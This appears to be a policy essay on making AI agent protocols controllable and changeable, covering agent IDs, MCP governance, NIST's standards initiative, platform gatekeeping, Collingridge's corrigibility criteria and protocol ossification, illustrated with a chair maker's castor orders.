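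An ID can also carry certificates, such as an auditor's statement that a person reviews every order above £10,000. A certificate's reliability depends on the issuer's checks. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often carried out no checks. One study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than sites without a certificate. Attribution also puts privacy at risk. If an ID's activity log leaked, attackers could pick out valuable targets, and a competitor could see where the chair maker buys its parts.

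A supplier could shape interactions with agents by opening an agent channel, a separate entrance for their traffic. If malicious text began spreading from agent to agent, the supplier could close this entrance while people continued to order through the website. A regulator could also use the channel to count orders placed by agents. An oversight layer detects actions that need review and lets someone stop them. The chair maker's approval step is a simple example, though staff may approve everything without reading if they are asked too often. A commitment device holds both sides to a deal. An escrow service, for example, could hold the chair maker's payment until the castors arrive. Software can release the payment automatically, but no protocol can verify that a castor fits the chair, so the software needs a reliable source of information about the physical goods.

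The third function deals with harm that has already happened. The company that deploys an agent often cannot see how the agent's messages affect other companies' systems, so Chan and colleagues suggest letting agents report incidents involving other agents. Someone would have to filter these reports, because an attacker could send thousands of false ones to distract the regulator from a real incident.

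Rollbacks undo an agent's actions, such as a mistaken order for 20,000 castors. Suppliers have reason to resist rollbacks, since they may already have bought steel for the order. Easy rollbacks would also give the chair maker less reason to check its agent's work. Chan and colleagues suggest making rollbacks available only to companies that pay an insurance premium or part of the loss. American legislators have imposed something similar to rollbacks before, by letting consumers dispute fraudulent card payments.

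These tools work best when a particular agent has done something wrong, and are weaker against harms that arise from many agents together. If sales agents match one another's prices to the penny, each may have a valid ID and a clean record, and there is no single order to reverse. Attribution would still help a regulator discover that the matching agents all run the same model.

### Standardising early or late

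Only some of the items on this list need a standard now. Chan and colleagues point out that oversight layers and rollbacks are useful even if few companies adopt them, while an agent ID is useful only if others recognise it. The chair maker can therefore add an approval step whenever it likes, but it cannot introduce a shared ID alone. Putting a tool in the protocol before thousands of companies build on it helps most when the tool depends on wide adoption.

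Some tools also lose their appeal with time. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025, agents had trouble using websites designed for people, which gave them a reason to use a dedicated channel. They warned that this might not last. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have since become so good at using web browsers that sites struggle to tell them from people. A purchasing agent that can use the supplier's ordinary website no longer needs an agent channel, so suppliers would have to attract agents to the channel in some other way, perhaps by letting them send more requests there.

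The argument for waiting is that an early standard may lock in the wrong design, as with the error-prone login method that MCP still supports as a fallback. A later standard can draw on experience, but companies then have to add it to systems already in use.

An early standard can also fail because nobody uses it. This happened to Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), the main 1980s rival to TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that now carries internet traffic. Bucknall and colleagues recount how international standards bodies developed OSI through national delegations over many years. The European Community, national telephone administrations and the computer makers IBM and DEC endorsed it, and American and European authorities mandated it.

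The bodies behind OSI tried to write complete specifications before anyone had built the systems. To satisfy competing interests, they made the specifications so complex that engineers struggled to make different companies' versions work together. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TCP/IP, required proposals to come with working software and revised them through use. By the early 1990s, many of the OSI committees were organising their work by email over TCP/IP. The World Wide Web then brought so many new users that replacing TCP/IP became practically impossible, and governments let their OSI mandates lapse.

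OSI may have failed because committees designed it in advance, without practical experience, but TCP/IP also had a head start. Universities and research centres already depended on TCP/IP, so even a simpler OSI might have lost. Both explanations lead to similar advice for agents. A government that commissioned a complete new agent protocol today would also be designing without experience, and it would have to compete with MCP, which is already established. The International Telecommunication Union, whose telegraph and telephone committee helped to develop OSI, has begun work on standards for agents. It will probably have more influence if it adds to protocols that companies already use.

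TCP/IP won through use, but it left out attribution, which would have helped later control. It could not check that a message came from the address it gave, so attackers could pose as trusted computers. A small part of OSI did survive. Its X.509 digital certificates, which tie a cryptographic key to a named owner, are still a foundation of internet security. This suggests that a formal committee can design a tool for attribution, provided that others can use it without adopting everything else the committee wrote.

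In the castor example, the maintainers of A2A could add an optional field to the Agent Card that names the company responsible for the agent. A dozen suppliers could try it, and a regulator could require it once it worked. Only a few hundred public cards exist, so correcting a mistake would take little work. The field would need to be easy to revise, because the first version is unlikely to be right.

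### Who decides what goes into the protocols

The people who control the protocol must agree to any such addition. Bucknall and colleagues compared the IETF with the bodies that govern MCP.

| | IETF | MCP and the Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone, and there is no membership | Anyone can contribute to MCP, but organisations join the foundation in tiers with different fees |
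| Who has the final say on the specification | Working groups reach rough consensus and a steering group approves the result | MCP's two lead maintainers, who sit above six core maintainers |
| Who chooses the leaders | Ten contributors, drawn at random each year, appoint many of them | MCP's leaders join by invitation, and eight companies appoint nearly all of the foundation's board |
| How long leaders serve | Mostly two years | MCP's lead maintainers serve for life |
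| How the community can remove a leader | Twenty eligible participants can start a recall, which needs three quarters of a randomly drawn committee | It has no means of doing so |

The eight companies are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They are the foundation's "platinum" members, a tier its charter caps at eight. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. Members in the next tier share one seat on the board, and the remaining members have no seat on either body. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter, including any increase in the cap.

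The foundation and the protocol are formally separate. The foundation's board handles the budget and decides which projects may join, while MCP's maintainers write the specification. But one of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the foundation's technical committee, and all of MCP's leaders work for the eight companies. Only the two lead maintainers can propose changes to MCP's governance, so they would have to start any reform that reduced their own authority.

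Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse anyone of abusing this power, and they acknowledge that concentrated power may make MCP more secure. Two people who want an identity field can add it much faster than a body that waits for consensus. The IETF is also less open in practice than its formal rules suggest. Its participants attend as individuals, but many work full-time for technology companies, and a tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of its draft documents from 2010 to 2019. Its open process also did not lead people to adopt its security standards quickly.

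Still, other software projects have avoided lifetime appointments with no means of removal. PyTorch, a set of tools for building AI models, also has a lead maintainer with the final say, but its core maintainers can vote that person out by a large majority. Another Linux Foundation body, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, has an advisory board for organisations that use its software without selling it, as the chair maker does. The Agentic AI Foundation has no such board, so if the chair maker wanted a clearer record of its agent's orders, it would have to persuade the maintainers.

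It could in principle leave, since the specification is open and anyone can copy it and develop a rival version. Bucknall and colleagues doubt this threat is realistic, because the companies that could make a rival succeed already support MCP through the foundation.

### What NIST's initiative has delivered

The American government has chosen to work with industry's protocols instead of writing its own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative will support industry-led standards, encourage open-source protocols, and carry out research on agent security and identity. Control is only one of its purposes, since it also aims to strengthen American leadership in international standards bodies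 and at "the technological frontier".

At the launch, NIST was seeking comments on a request for information on agent security, due in March, and a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove their authority, due in April. It planned meetings from April on what was holding back adoption in particular industries and promised guidelines in the months ahead. In October, Bucknall and colleagues listed the same two documents as the work the initiative had supported so far. NIST staff have also written a series of blog posts on agent identity, starting in August with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026). The second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October.

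NIST has moved further on incident response. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which it wrote with two security agencies, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, and informing the government and affected parties. ("Super intelligence" is the document's term for advanced AI systems.) The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. This definition would exclude an attack in which a command hidden in a supplier's product description diverted the chair maker's order.

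These documents address two of Chan and colleagues' functions, attribution and response, so NIST appears to be working on suitable problems. But almost ten months after the launch, they are still requests for advice, general principles and voluntary practices, and none gives a protocol's maintainers a specification to implement. Over the same period, MCP's maintainers published the largest revision in the protocol's history. NIST's caution may spare it OSI's fate, but the maintainers are meanwhile deciding many of the details on which later control will depend.

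### When the control point has an owner

A serious objection to building control into infrastructure is that whoever runs the control point becomes entrenched along with it. An ID that lets a regulator trace a purchasing agent also lets a marketplace recognise the agent and turn it away.

Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* describes a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. In November 2025, Amazon took action over Comet, a Perplexity browser whose agent searches for products and buys them. Amazon alleged that Comet falsely identified itself as Google Chrome and exposed customers' data to criminals. Perplexity replied that the agent was its user's authorised representative. Pattison and colleagues think the preliminary injunction in the case moves towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. Under such a rule, an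 agent that identifies itself honestly can be easier to exclude than one that disguises itself.

Chaffer agrees with Amazon that agents must identify themselves, but wants them to do so through open protocols instead of each platform's own system. If agents can prove who they are only through a few central registries, whoever runs those registries will decide which agents can act. Chaffer would let users decide whom an agent represents and platforms decide where it may go. That division would still leave Amazon free to refuse every agent except its own.

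In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect platforms to use that kind of power. They distinguish platform agents, which serve the company that runs them, from agent advocates, which act only for their users. Suppose a marketplace for furniture parts offers the chair maker a free purchasing agent. After three years, the agent has data on which suppliers deliver late and which defects the factory will tolerate. It may also favour castors from suppliers that pay the marketplace for promotion. The chair maker could switch to another agent, but the new one would have to collect the data on suppliers and defects from scratch.

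Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to become the default, because platforms already have the users, the data and large investments to recover. This forecast is based on how platforms have behaved in search, shopping and social media. It seems more likely to hold for consumers than for a manufacturer, which can pay for its own agent and often deals with suppliers directly. An agent advocate could run on the chair maker's own computers or in an encrypted private cloud, where the marketplace could not see its records. To make agent advocates possible, Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and to AI models that platforms do not own, open standards for interoperability and safety, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

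Open standards will not help if platforms may legally block any agent that uses them. Pattison and colleagues argue that American law currently gives platforms nearly unlimited discretion to do this, through their terms of service and a computer-crime statute written long before AI agents. They propose three principles:

- **Delegation:** someone who is entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an authorised agent.
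- **Transparency:** agents should identify themselves and whom they act for, and platforms should disclose which agents they block and why.
- **Proportional restriction:** a platform may restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means that works.

Under these principles, the furniture marketplace could limit how many requests an agent sends each minute if its servers were overloaded, but it could not ban outside agents to protect its own. If a person could use a service anonymously, an agent would normally have to show only that somebody had authorised it.

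One step in the argument for delegation is weak. Pattison and colleagues accept that a service may stop customers from sharing access with other people, who might otherwise have paid for it. They say agents are different because an agent gains no private benefit. This may be true of the agent, but the company that supplies it earns money by making other companies' services more convenient. Those services also bear costs. Platforms told the researchers that an agent answering a single query can generate twenty times the traffic of a human user. This could justify charging a fee for agent access, though not banning it.

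The transparency principle bears most directly on early standards because it requires platforms to account for what they do with identifying information if agents must provide it. Some American legislators are interested in this area. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, whose full title refers to "nondiscriminatory transfer".

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, are less confident that good principles will survive once engineers have built the system. They studied four older technologies that promised to act for users: ad blockers, spam filters, recommender systems and automated financial advisers. In 2019, Google announced a change, called Manifest V3, to how extensions work in its Chrome browser. Extensions had been able to inspect and block each request as it happened. Under Manifest V3, they must submit their rules in advance,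 and Chrome limits how many can be active. The change reduced what ad blockers could do, although Google banned none of them and said the change was for security and speed. The ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully on Firefox, which kept the older system.

The history of spam filters is harder to judge. Volunteers and small operators once kept public lists of spammers, and people could dispute an entry. Large email providers replaced the lists with private filters trained on their own data. Inboxes became much cleaner, but small senders whose messages disappeared could no longer find out why or dispute the decision. Gamba and colleagues call this foreclosure, meaning that users get a better service but lose the means of challenging how it works. They concede that they cannot tell from their cases whether cleaner inboxes required this loss. Most users probably think the exchange was worth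 it, but a small business that cannot reach its customers might not.

A shared register of fraudulent agents could develop in the same way. It would protect the chair maker from many bad suppliers, but it might exclude an honest castor maker whose agent behaved unusually during a software update. Gamba and colleagues use the four histories to derive three conditions that help people challenge such decisions. Outsiders need the ability to observe what the system does, some infrastructure that the dominant company does not control, and a formal way to contest its rules.

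MCP partly meets these conditions. Its design discussions are public and anyone can run their own server, but most agents run on the systems of companies that decide which servers the agents may use. Users' organisations have no formal standing in the Agentic AI Foundation, and those harmed by a change to the specification have no procedure for challenging it. The reason to add one now is that the institutions are still young. From the start, a fraud register could similarly publish its criteria and give excluded companies a right of appeal.

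### Signs that an early standard is failing

A standard can look successful because companies comply with it on paper. Gamba and colleagues describe how European rules made automated financial advisers disclose how they assessed a customer's appetite for risk. Firms complied, but kept their commercial discretion over how they worded the questionnaires and which default funds they chose. In an agent ecosystem, every order an agent places might carry a valid ID that leads to a company with no staff and an unanswered email address. A regulator could test for this by choosing a hundred orders at random each quarter and trying to reach the person responsible for each agent. The share it reaches would be a better measure of the standard than the share of orders with an ID.

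Another bad sign is that people avoid the standard when they have real work to do, as the OSI committees did when they organised their meetings over TCP/IP. Agents that pose as human customers are a current example. A supplier can compare the number of orders labelled as coming from agents with the number placed faster than a person could type. If the second number is much larger, many agents are unlabelled. A regulator can test a certificate by comparing complaints about certified and uncertified agents. TRUSTe's record suggests that dishonest companies may be especially keen to buy a certificate when nobody checks.

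It is harder to tell whether one firm can block changes, because a refusal may be reasonable. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits pass certain start-up commands to a computer's operating system without checking them, so an attacker who could alter an application's settings could run any program. Anthropic replied that this was not a flaw in MCP, because the protocol assumes the settings are trustworthy, and that application developers should provide the safeguards. One proposed remedy was to launch only verified servers, but Bucknall and colleagues note that this would have stopped every existing server started by such commands from launching until its owner published the required information.

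That refusal is weak evidence of obstruction, since the change would have put a real burden on many companies. A pattern of refusals would be stronger evidence, and a regulator can look for one because MCP publishes its decisions and the discussions behind them. The regulator can list the proposals that would mainly protect outsiders and count how many the maintainers accept, particularly when the burden would fall on the eight companies. If the companies extend the three-year veto in the foundation's charter when it expires, or keep the cap on platinum members while MCP becomes harder to leave, regulators should put less trust in the foundation to add safeguards voluntarily.

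## Designing agent infrastructure so that it can be changed

The first identity field for agents will probably have flaws. It may have room for only one responsible company when an order needs two, or criminals may learn to copy another company's entry. Collingridge expected mistakes like these in every new technology, and he recommended choosing designs that let people correct them before they become expensive.

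### Collingridge's criteria

Collingridge called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only a little damage, which they can soon undo. Three quantities determine how well a decision meets this standard:

- The error cost is what the mistake costs while it lasts.
- The response time is how long people take to discover the mistake and correct it.
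- The control cost is what the remedy itself costs.

If the error cost is a steady *e* a week, the response time is *t* weeks and the control cost is *K*, the mistake costs *et* + *K*. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps ordering castors that scratch wooden floors, and returned chairs cost the company £2,000 a week. If staff take five weeks to notice and one week to change the order, and the change costs £3,000, the mistake costs 2,000 × 6 + 3,000 = £15,000. If they checked the returns every week and noticed after one, it would cost 2,000 × 2 + 3,000 = £7,000.

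In a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge treats corrigibility as equivalent to controllability and flexibility. A controllable system responds quickly to correction and loses little performance through error, while flexibility means keeping future options open. Genus and Stirling add another aim from his book, insensitivity to error, which means that a mistaken choice leads to nearly the same result as the right one. For example, a chair maker with two months of castors in its warehouse is protected in this way against an agent that orders late.

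Genus and Stirling also interpret controllability more broadly, as society's power to influence a technology's direction in good time and at reasonable cost. In this sense, a technology can be corrigible without being very controllable. MCP's maintainers showed that they can correct their own mistakes when they replaced a basic part of their design 20 months after launch, but the chair maker has almost no influence over which mistakes they correct next.

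Keeping agent infrastructure changeable costs money. Collingridge wrote that high controllability usually has to be paid for by "high control costs". This is confusing, because he defined control cost as the cost of the remedy and wanted it to be low. He seems to have meant the price of staying able to change, which a company pays in advance whether or not it changes anything. Where nobody can estimate the control cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since people lose less by abandoning them. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones, even if that meant losing some economies of scale.

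### Whether firms are building too much capacity for agents

The hedging circle, in which energy planners build for a generous forecast that then seems to come true, depends on what the planners count as a mistake. Building too little causes blackouts for which everyone blames them, but extra demand hides the mistake of building too much. Against a generous forecast, another large power station looks safe, while energy efficiency and small local generators look risky.

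A marketplace for furniture parts could make its own forecast come true in the same way. Suppose it expects purchasing agents to send ten times as many requests next year. It fears losing orders more than having idle servers, so it expands its capacity tenfold and lets agents send requests for free. The agents' developers respond by having each agent request quotations from 300 suppliers instead of three. Traffic rises as forecast, without any increase in purchases.

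This is a conjecture, but the marketplace can test it by comparing the growth in requests with the growth in completed orders, and by charging a small fee per request for a month to see how much of the traffic remains. It can also expand in small steps. Servers rented by the hour are easy to give up, so a wrong forecast costs little. Large data centres are more like Collingridge's power stations, because they take years to build and their owners then have a strong incentive to find uses for them.

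### Design choices for the castor order

Several familiar engineering practices apply Collingridge's criteria to agent infrastructure. Each of them has a price.

| Design choice | What the chair maker gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Version negotiation | It can upgrade in a different month from its suppliers | Engineers must maintain old and new versions together |
| Published end dates for old versions | It can schedule the work before anything breaks | It must rebuild connections that still work |
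| Replaceable models | It can switch if a model's price or behaviour changes | Features that only one model offers |
| Adapters between protocols | It can buy from suppliers that do not use A2A | Details that one of the protocols cannot express |
| Credentials that expire | A stolen credential soon stops working | Orders fail whenever renewal fails |
| More than one supplier | Orders continue if one supplier's system fails | Volume discounts |

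According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) versioning guide, each request states which version it uses. A server that does not support that version returns an error listing the ones it does, and the client can retry with a version they share. This removes part of the coordination problem in Arthur's model of competing technologies, because a company that adopts a new version early can still deal with everyone else. But the guide allows software to support several versions without requiring it, so a supplier that drops the old version on the first day will still cut off customers who have not upgraded.

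To keep its model replaceable, the chair maker has to store its instructions, spending limits and invented test orders outside the model supplier's product. It can then run the same thousand test orders on a rival model and compare the results before it switches.

An adapter translates messages from one protocol into another. It can translate every word correctly and still lose the intended meaning, because most agent protocols leave meaning to be defined in each application's code. If the chair maker and its supplier have agreed in their code that "30 days" means calendar days, an adapter to a third company's system will not pass on that definition.

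Expiring credentials limit how long misuse can continue without a response. If a credential lasts a week, a thief can use it for at most a week, even if nobody notices the theft. Renewal also gives a standards body a regular chance to change the rules, for instance by requiring every agent to name a responsible company from its next renewal. Whoever issues renewals gains power over every agent that needs one, so expiring credentials need the same right of appeal as a fraud register.

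### Protocol ossification

Protocol designers usually include an extension point, such as a version number or a list of optional features, so that later engineers can add to the protocol. Software should ignore whatever it does not recognise. If nobody adds anything for years, however, programmers can break this rule without noticing, because their software works with every message it has received. Connections then fail when somebody uses the extension point, a problem engineers call ossification.

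Some of the internet's most important protocols have become difficult to change. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021), published as RFC 9170, describes how this happened to Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A TLS client used to announce the highest version it supported, and the server was supposed to choose the highest version that both supported. So many servers and intermediate devices mishandled unfamiliar version numbers that clients could not announce a new version without losing connections. The designers of TLS 1.3 had to abandon the mechanism and invent another.

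Even rare faults can block a change. TCP Fast Open, a method of starting connections sooner, depended on nearly universal support, so the very few network paths that rejected it were enough to prevent its deployment. Email remains easy to extend because people add new header fields to messages all the time, and mail software that didn't ignore unfamiliar ones would fail at once. Header fields on the web are also still easy to extend, although their syntax is poor enough that engineers are still trying to improve it. Thomson and Pauly conclude that regular use protects an extension point better than good design does.

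When real use of an extension mechanism is too rare to expose faults, software can imitate that use. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020), published as RFC 8701, reserves groups of values that will never be given a meaning. A client adds one or more of these values, chosen at random, to the list of features it offers. A correct server ignores them, but a faulty one breaks the connection, so its maker discovers the fault while few people depend on the product.

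Benjamin adds that the client should not retry a failed connection without the meaningless value, because the retry would succeed and hide the fault. He also warns that if the client changes the position of its values on every connection, an ordinary automatic retry may hide the fault in the same way. Keeping one arrangement for a whole software release tests fewer cases but catches more of the faults in them.

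Thomson and Pauly describe the technique's limits. It exercises only a small part of an extension mechanism, and it could not have kept the old TLS version number usable, because a client cannot announce a false highest version and then continue normally. It has exposed faults in TLS, but nobody has shown that it works generally. It also needs enough participants who will accept some failed connections. A chair maker that loses an order whenever a supplier's server is faulty has little reason to volunteer. A large AI company whose agents contact thousands of servers is better placed to participate, since server owners will want to fix faults that block those agents.

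Unlike TLS software, a language model may interpret a meaningless field in a message instead of ignoring it. For example, an invented Agent Card entry called "priority-terms" might change which supplier the model prefers. Test values for agents should therefore look meaningless to both models and parsers, and ordinary code should remove them before the model reads the rest of the message.

MCP already shows mild ossification. The July 2026 version lets a client begin by asking a server which versions it supports, but some older servers that run on the user's own computer never answer an unfamiliar opening request. The client then waits for the full time limit before it falls back to the old procedure, as Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains. According to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, the official TypeScript kit still uses the old procedure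 by default. This avoids the delay, but many new programs will not exercise the new mechanism as a result.

The protocol's newer extension system has better prospects. The trade publication PPC Land reports that extensions now have their own maintainers and a release cycle separate from the core protocol. The maintainers also moved a feature for long-running tasks from the core into an extension. Every company that needs such tasks will now use the extension system and so help to keep it working.

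### MCP's record of changes

MCP gets a new version date only when its maintainers make a change that older software cannot handle. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts the July release as the fifth. Four incompatible revisions therefore followed the original within 20 months, or one every five months on average. The amount of notice users received varied widely.

| Feature | What the maintainers did | Notice |
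|---|---|---|
| Batching (several requests in one message) | Added it in March 2025 and removed it in June 2025 | No deprecation period |
| SSE, an early way of reaching remote servers | Deprecated it in March 2025 | No removal date for over a year |
| Sessions and the opening handshake | Removed them in July 2026 | A release candidate, but no deprecation period |
| Dynamic Client Registration, the error-prone login method | Deprecated it in July 2026 | At least twelve months |
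| Roots, Sampling and Logging, three lesser features | Deprecated them in July 2026 | At least twelve months |

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, the same release removed sessions without a deprecation period and introduced a rule requiring such periods. Sessions let a server recognise successive requests as part of one conversation, and developers who relied on them will have some work to do, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. The order is defensible because, if the rule had come first, companies would have spent another year building on a design that the maintainers had already decided to drop.

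Under the Model Context Protocol deprecation policy, a feature must stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the release that first marks it as deprecated. The maintainers can shorten this to 90 days for a security flaw that attackers are exploiting or that a published advisory describes, if no fix exists that would keep the feature. Official software development kits must mark deprecated features so that programmers see a warning. Large companies had pressed for a way to retire old features, and at a meeting in New York they described indefinite support for past versions as "corrosive tech debt".

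The twelve months are a minimum, and the maintainers may keep a deprecated feature for as long as they like. The minimum is useful to the chair maker, which learns how long its connections are safe. It is less useful to a regulator who wants the old login method gone, because there is no deadline for removing it. The 90-day exception probably would not have helped the regulator either, because many of the method's flaws came from incorrect implementation, which a server's owner can fix without removing the method.

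The policy sets no minimum time for the official kits to support each version, a gap acknowledged in its text. If a kit supports only the latest version, a company that updates rarely could go from a kit released before the warning to one without the feature. The policy as adopted allowed SSE to be removed after three months, whereas the release announcement promised a "year-long offramp". The maintainers may deprecate a feature because hardly anyone uses it, but they have no shared usage data and must rely on what the kits' developers tell them.

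So far, MCP's maintainers have been able to change it easily, partly because users had to adapt to sudden removals. The policy shifts some of that burden back to the maintainers. Except under the 90-day rule, they must wait until at least July 2027 to remove any feature first deprecated in July 2026, so the policy has yet to face its main test.

### How much changeability to buy

Suppose the chair maker is choosing between two designs for a purchasing system that it will use for three years. The first costs £100,000 and relies on one supplier for its model, software and identity service. If the company had to replace this system, the engineering would cost £150,000 and take 26 weeks, during which faulty or missing orders would cost £5,000 a week. The total cost of replacement would be £150,000 + (26 × £5,000) = £280,000.

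The second design has an adapter between the company's own records and the supplier's product. It costs £130,000, but a replacement would take only four weeks and £30,000 of engineering, or £50,000 with the losses included. If *C* is what a design costs at the start, *R* is what replacing it costs and *p* is the chance of a replacement within the three years, the two designs cost the same when

*C*₁ + *pR*₁ = *C*₂ + *pR*₂, so *p* = (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*R*₁ − *R*₂)

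Here that is 30,000/230,000, or about 13%. Above that chance, the dearer design is the better buy.

This assumes the adapter works when the company needs it. Adapters ossify as protocols do. The supplier renames a field, someone changes the purchasing software to match, and the adapter's second connection stops working without anyone noticing, because it carries no orders. If an untested adapter has an even chance of failing, and failure means redoing all the work of the first design, the average cost of replacement rises to £165,000. Suppose the company could spend £5,000 over the three years to send a few real orders through a second supplier's product each month and repair whatever broke.

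| Design | Cost at the start | Cost of replacement | Better than one supplier if the chance of replacement is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | £100,000 | £280,000 | |
| Adapter, never tested | £130,000 | £165,000 | 26% |
| Adapter, tested monthly | £135,000 | £50,000 | 15% |

If the chance of replacement is 20%, the three designs cost £156,000, £163,000 and £145,000 on average. An untested adapter is then worse than no adapter, because the company has paid for something that may not work when a replacement is needed.

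A second supplier can fail in a similar way. If the chair maker uses two agent products that are each out of service on 1% of days, and the outages are independent, both fail together on one day in 10,000. But if both products run on the same company's model, and the model causes 80% of each product's outages, they fail together on at least 0.8% of days, which is 80 times as often. Their bad decisions will coincide too. The chair maker can ask each supplier to disclose its model, and it can run the same test orders through both products. If both products mishandle the same orders, the second is a poor backup, whatever the suppliers disclose.

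### Croy's objection

The 13% and 15% thresholds are useful only to someone who can roughly estimate *p*, and Croy objects to Collingridge that nobody can do this early in a technology's life. Nobody can say what correction will cost at that stage either. In 1908, for example, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution from cars, because they lacked the foresight and the instruments.

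Croy makes the same complaint about keeping options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number that remain is always practically infinite, so counting them is pointless. By adopting MCP, the chair maker rules out some designs and gains access to thousands of servers. What matters is whether it keeps the options it will want, and it cannot identify those without some ability to predict. Croy adds that an urgent goal, such as a cure for AIDS, can justify a less flexible design. (The urgency in agent markets is often a race between companies to sell first, which is a weaker excuse when other people bear the cost of a rigid product.)

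Croy quotes Collingridge's answer that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. The chair maker, for example, can measure how many weeks it needs to swap its model without knowing why it might have to. But that measures only how flexible the company is, and Croy is right that the value of that flexibility depends on what goes wrong.

The best reply uses another of Collingridge's ideas. Genus and Stirling explain that, to avoid big mistakes, people may only need to know about a class of similar decisions, even if they lack knowledge of the technology in question. AI companies release and withdraw models so often that the chair maker will almost certainly have to replace its model within three years, though nobody can say which fault will force it to. The same reasoning applies to MCP, which has had an incompatible revision every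 five months. Bank transfers change far more slowly. The company should therefore pay for a replaceable model and a tested MCP connection, and could reasonably save its money on the payment layer. It can make these choices without a precise forecast, by judging whether each layer falls above or below 15%.

This reply works better for the frequency of mistakes than for their severity. The £5,000 a week in the example comes from ordinary disruption, whereas a new kind of fraud that spreads between agents doesn't belong to any class of events with a past record. Croy's advice to develop several designs at once, some of them easy to change, is more useful here. For example, a standards body could let two identity schemes for agents run side by side for a few years. Some suppliers would have to support both, and each scheme would have a weaker network effect than a single scheme would.

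### Robots and medical devices

All the designs so far assume that someone can replace software in weeks, but agents that control machines are harder to change. In their position paper *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, which reports no measurements, Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) point out that models, prompts and tool interfaces change within days or weeks, while robots, vehicles and medical devices may stay in service for decades. They warn of "agentic ossification", in which identity systems, safety mechanisms and model interfaces become fixed before anyone understands their long-term effects.

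Suppose the chair maker buys a robot to unload castors and expects it to last 15 years. MCP's maintainers have discussed releasing a new version every six months, which would mean about 30 versions in the robot's lifetime. A twelve-month deprecation period, though generous for a web service, is short for a machine meant to last that long. Updating the robot each time would be expensive, and Morabito and Tatipamula note that partial upgrades leave an owner with a fleet of slightly different machines. Replacing machines early to keep up with AI would cost even more.

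Earlier connected devices show some of what can go wrong. Manufacturers sold cameras and video recorders with passwords that owners could not change and software that nobody could update, and the Mirai botnet took over large numbers of them to attack other systems. In other cases, updates failed, companies changed the online services that devices relied on, or security certificates expired in unmaintained equipment. Expiry protects the chair maker against a stolen credential, but it can also disable a machine whose owner has forgotten that the machine has a credential.

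One remedy is to keep the parts that change quickly out of the machine. The chair maker could put a small computer in the warehouse that exchanges messages with suppliers in the current version of MCP and sends the robot a short, fixed set of commands. It could then replace the computer every few years without changing the robot. This follows Morabito and Tatipamula's recommendation to put stable interfaces between layers so that each can develop separately. Their warning about standards that come too early also applies, because the fixed commands might lack something that turns out to matter, such as a way to record who gave the order. The command set therefore needs an extension point, and the warehouse computer should use it regularly.

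For a medical device, even a small change may require new safety approval, so the response time stays long however well engineers design the software. Morabito and Tatipamula describe an insulin pump in which a sensor measures glucose, a model predicts how the patient will respond, and the pump adjusts the dose after a check against safety rules. If the model has a fault, the manufacturer may need months to correct it in every pump. Reducing the error cost then matters more than reducing the control cost. A dose limit built into the pump, where the model cannot alter it, protects the patient against unforeseen faults, although it will not prevent a harmful dose below the limit.

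The pump's credentials should also expire differently from a purchasing agent's. When they lapse, the pump could refuse new instructions but continue to deliver insulin within a preset range. Nobody could then correct the pump remotely, which is a serious problem for the patient if the manufacturer has gone out of business. Before approving such a device, a regulator could require the manufacturer to deposit its source code and update keys with another organisation that can take over.

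## Changing agent infrastructure that is already entrenched

Designing for replacement helps with systems that nobody has built yet. The chair maker also depends on widely used systems with known faults, such as MCP's first login method for remote servers. MCP's maintainers deprecated that method in July 2026, but deprecation only warns programmers. Someone still has to persuade the owners of a great many servers to stop using it, and most of those owners are independent.

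### The steps of a transition

Internet engineers have attempted changes like this for decades. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017), published as RFC 8170, collects their experience for the Internet Architecture Board, a senior technical committee of the IETF. When a new mechanism is incompatible with the old one, the change may go through a pilot, a period when both run side by side, deprecation of the old mechanism and its removal. The table adapts these phases to the move away from MCP's old login method, which is already past the pilot.

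| Step | What happens to the old login method | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new adoption | New servers no longer use it | Developers of MCP's software kits, who choose the defaults, and the catalogues that list servers |
| Run old and new together | Servers and clients accept both methods | Server owners and makers of AI applications |
| Migrate | Existing servers move to the new method | Server owners and their software suppliers |
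| Switch the old method off | Clients refuse it and the specification drops it | Makers of AI applications, then MCP's maintainers |

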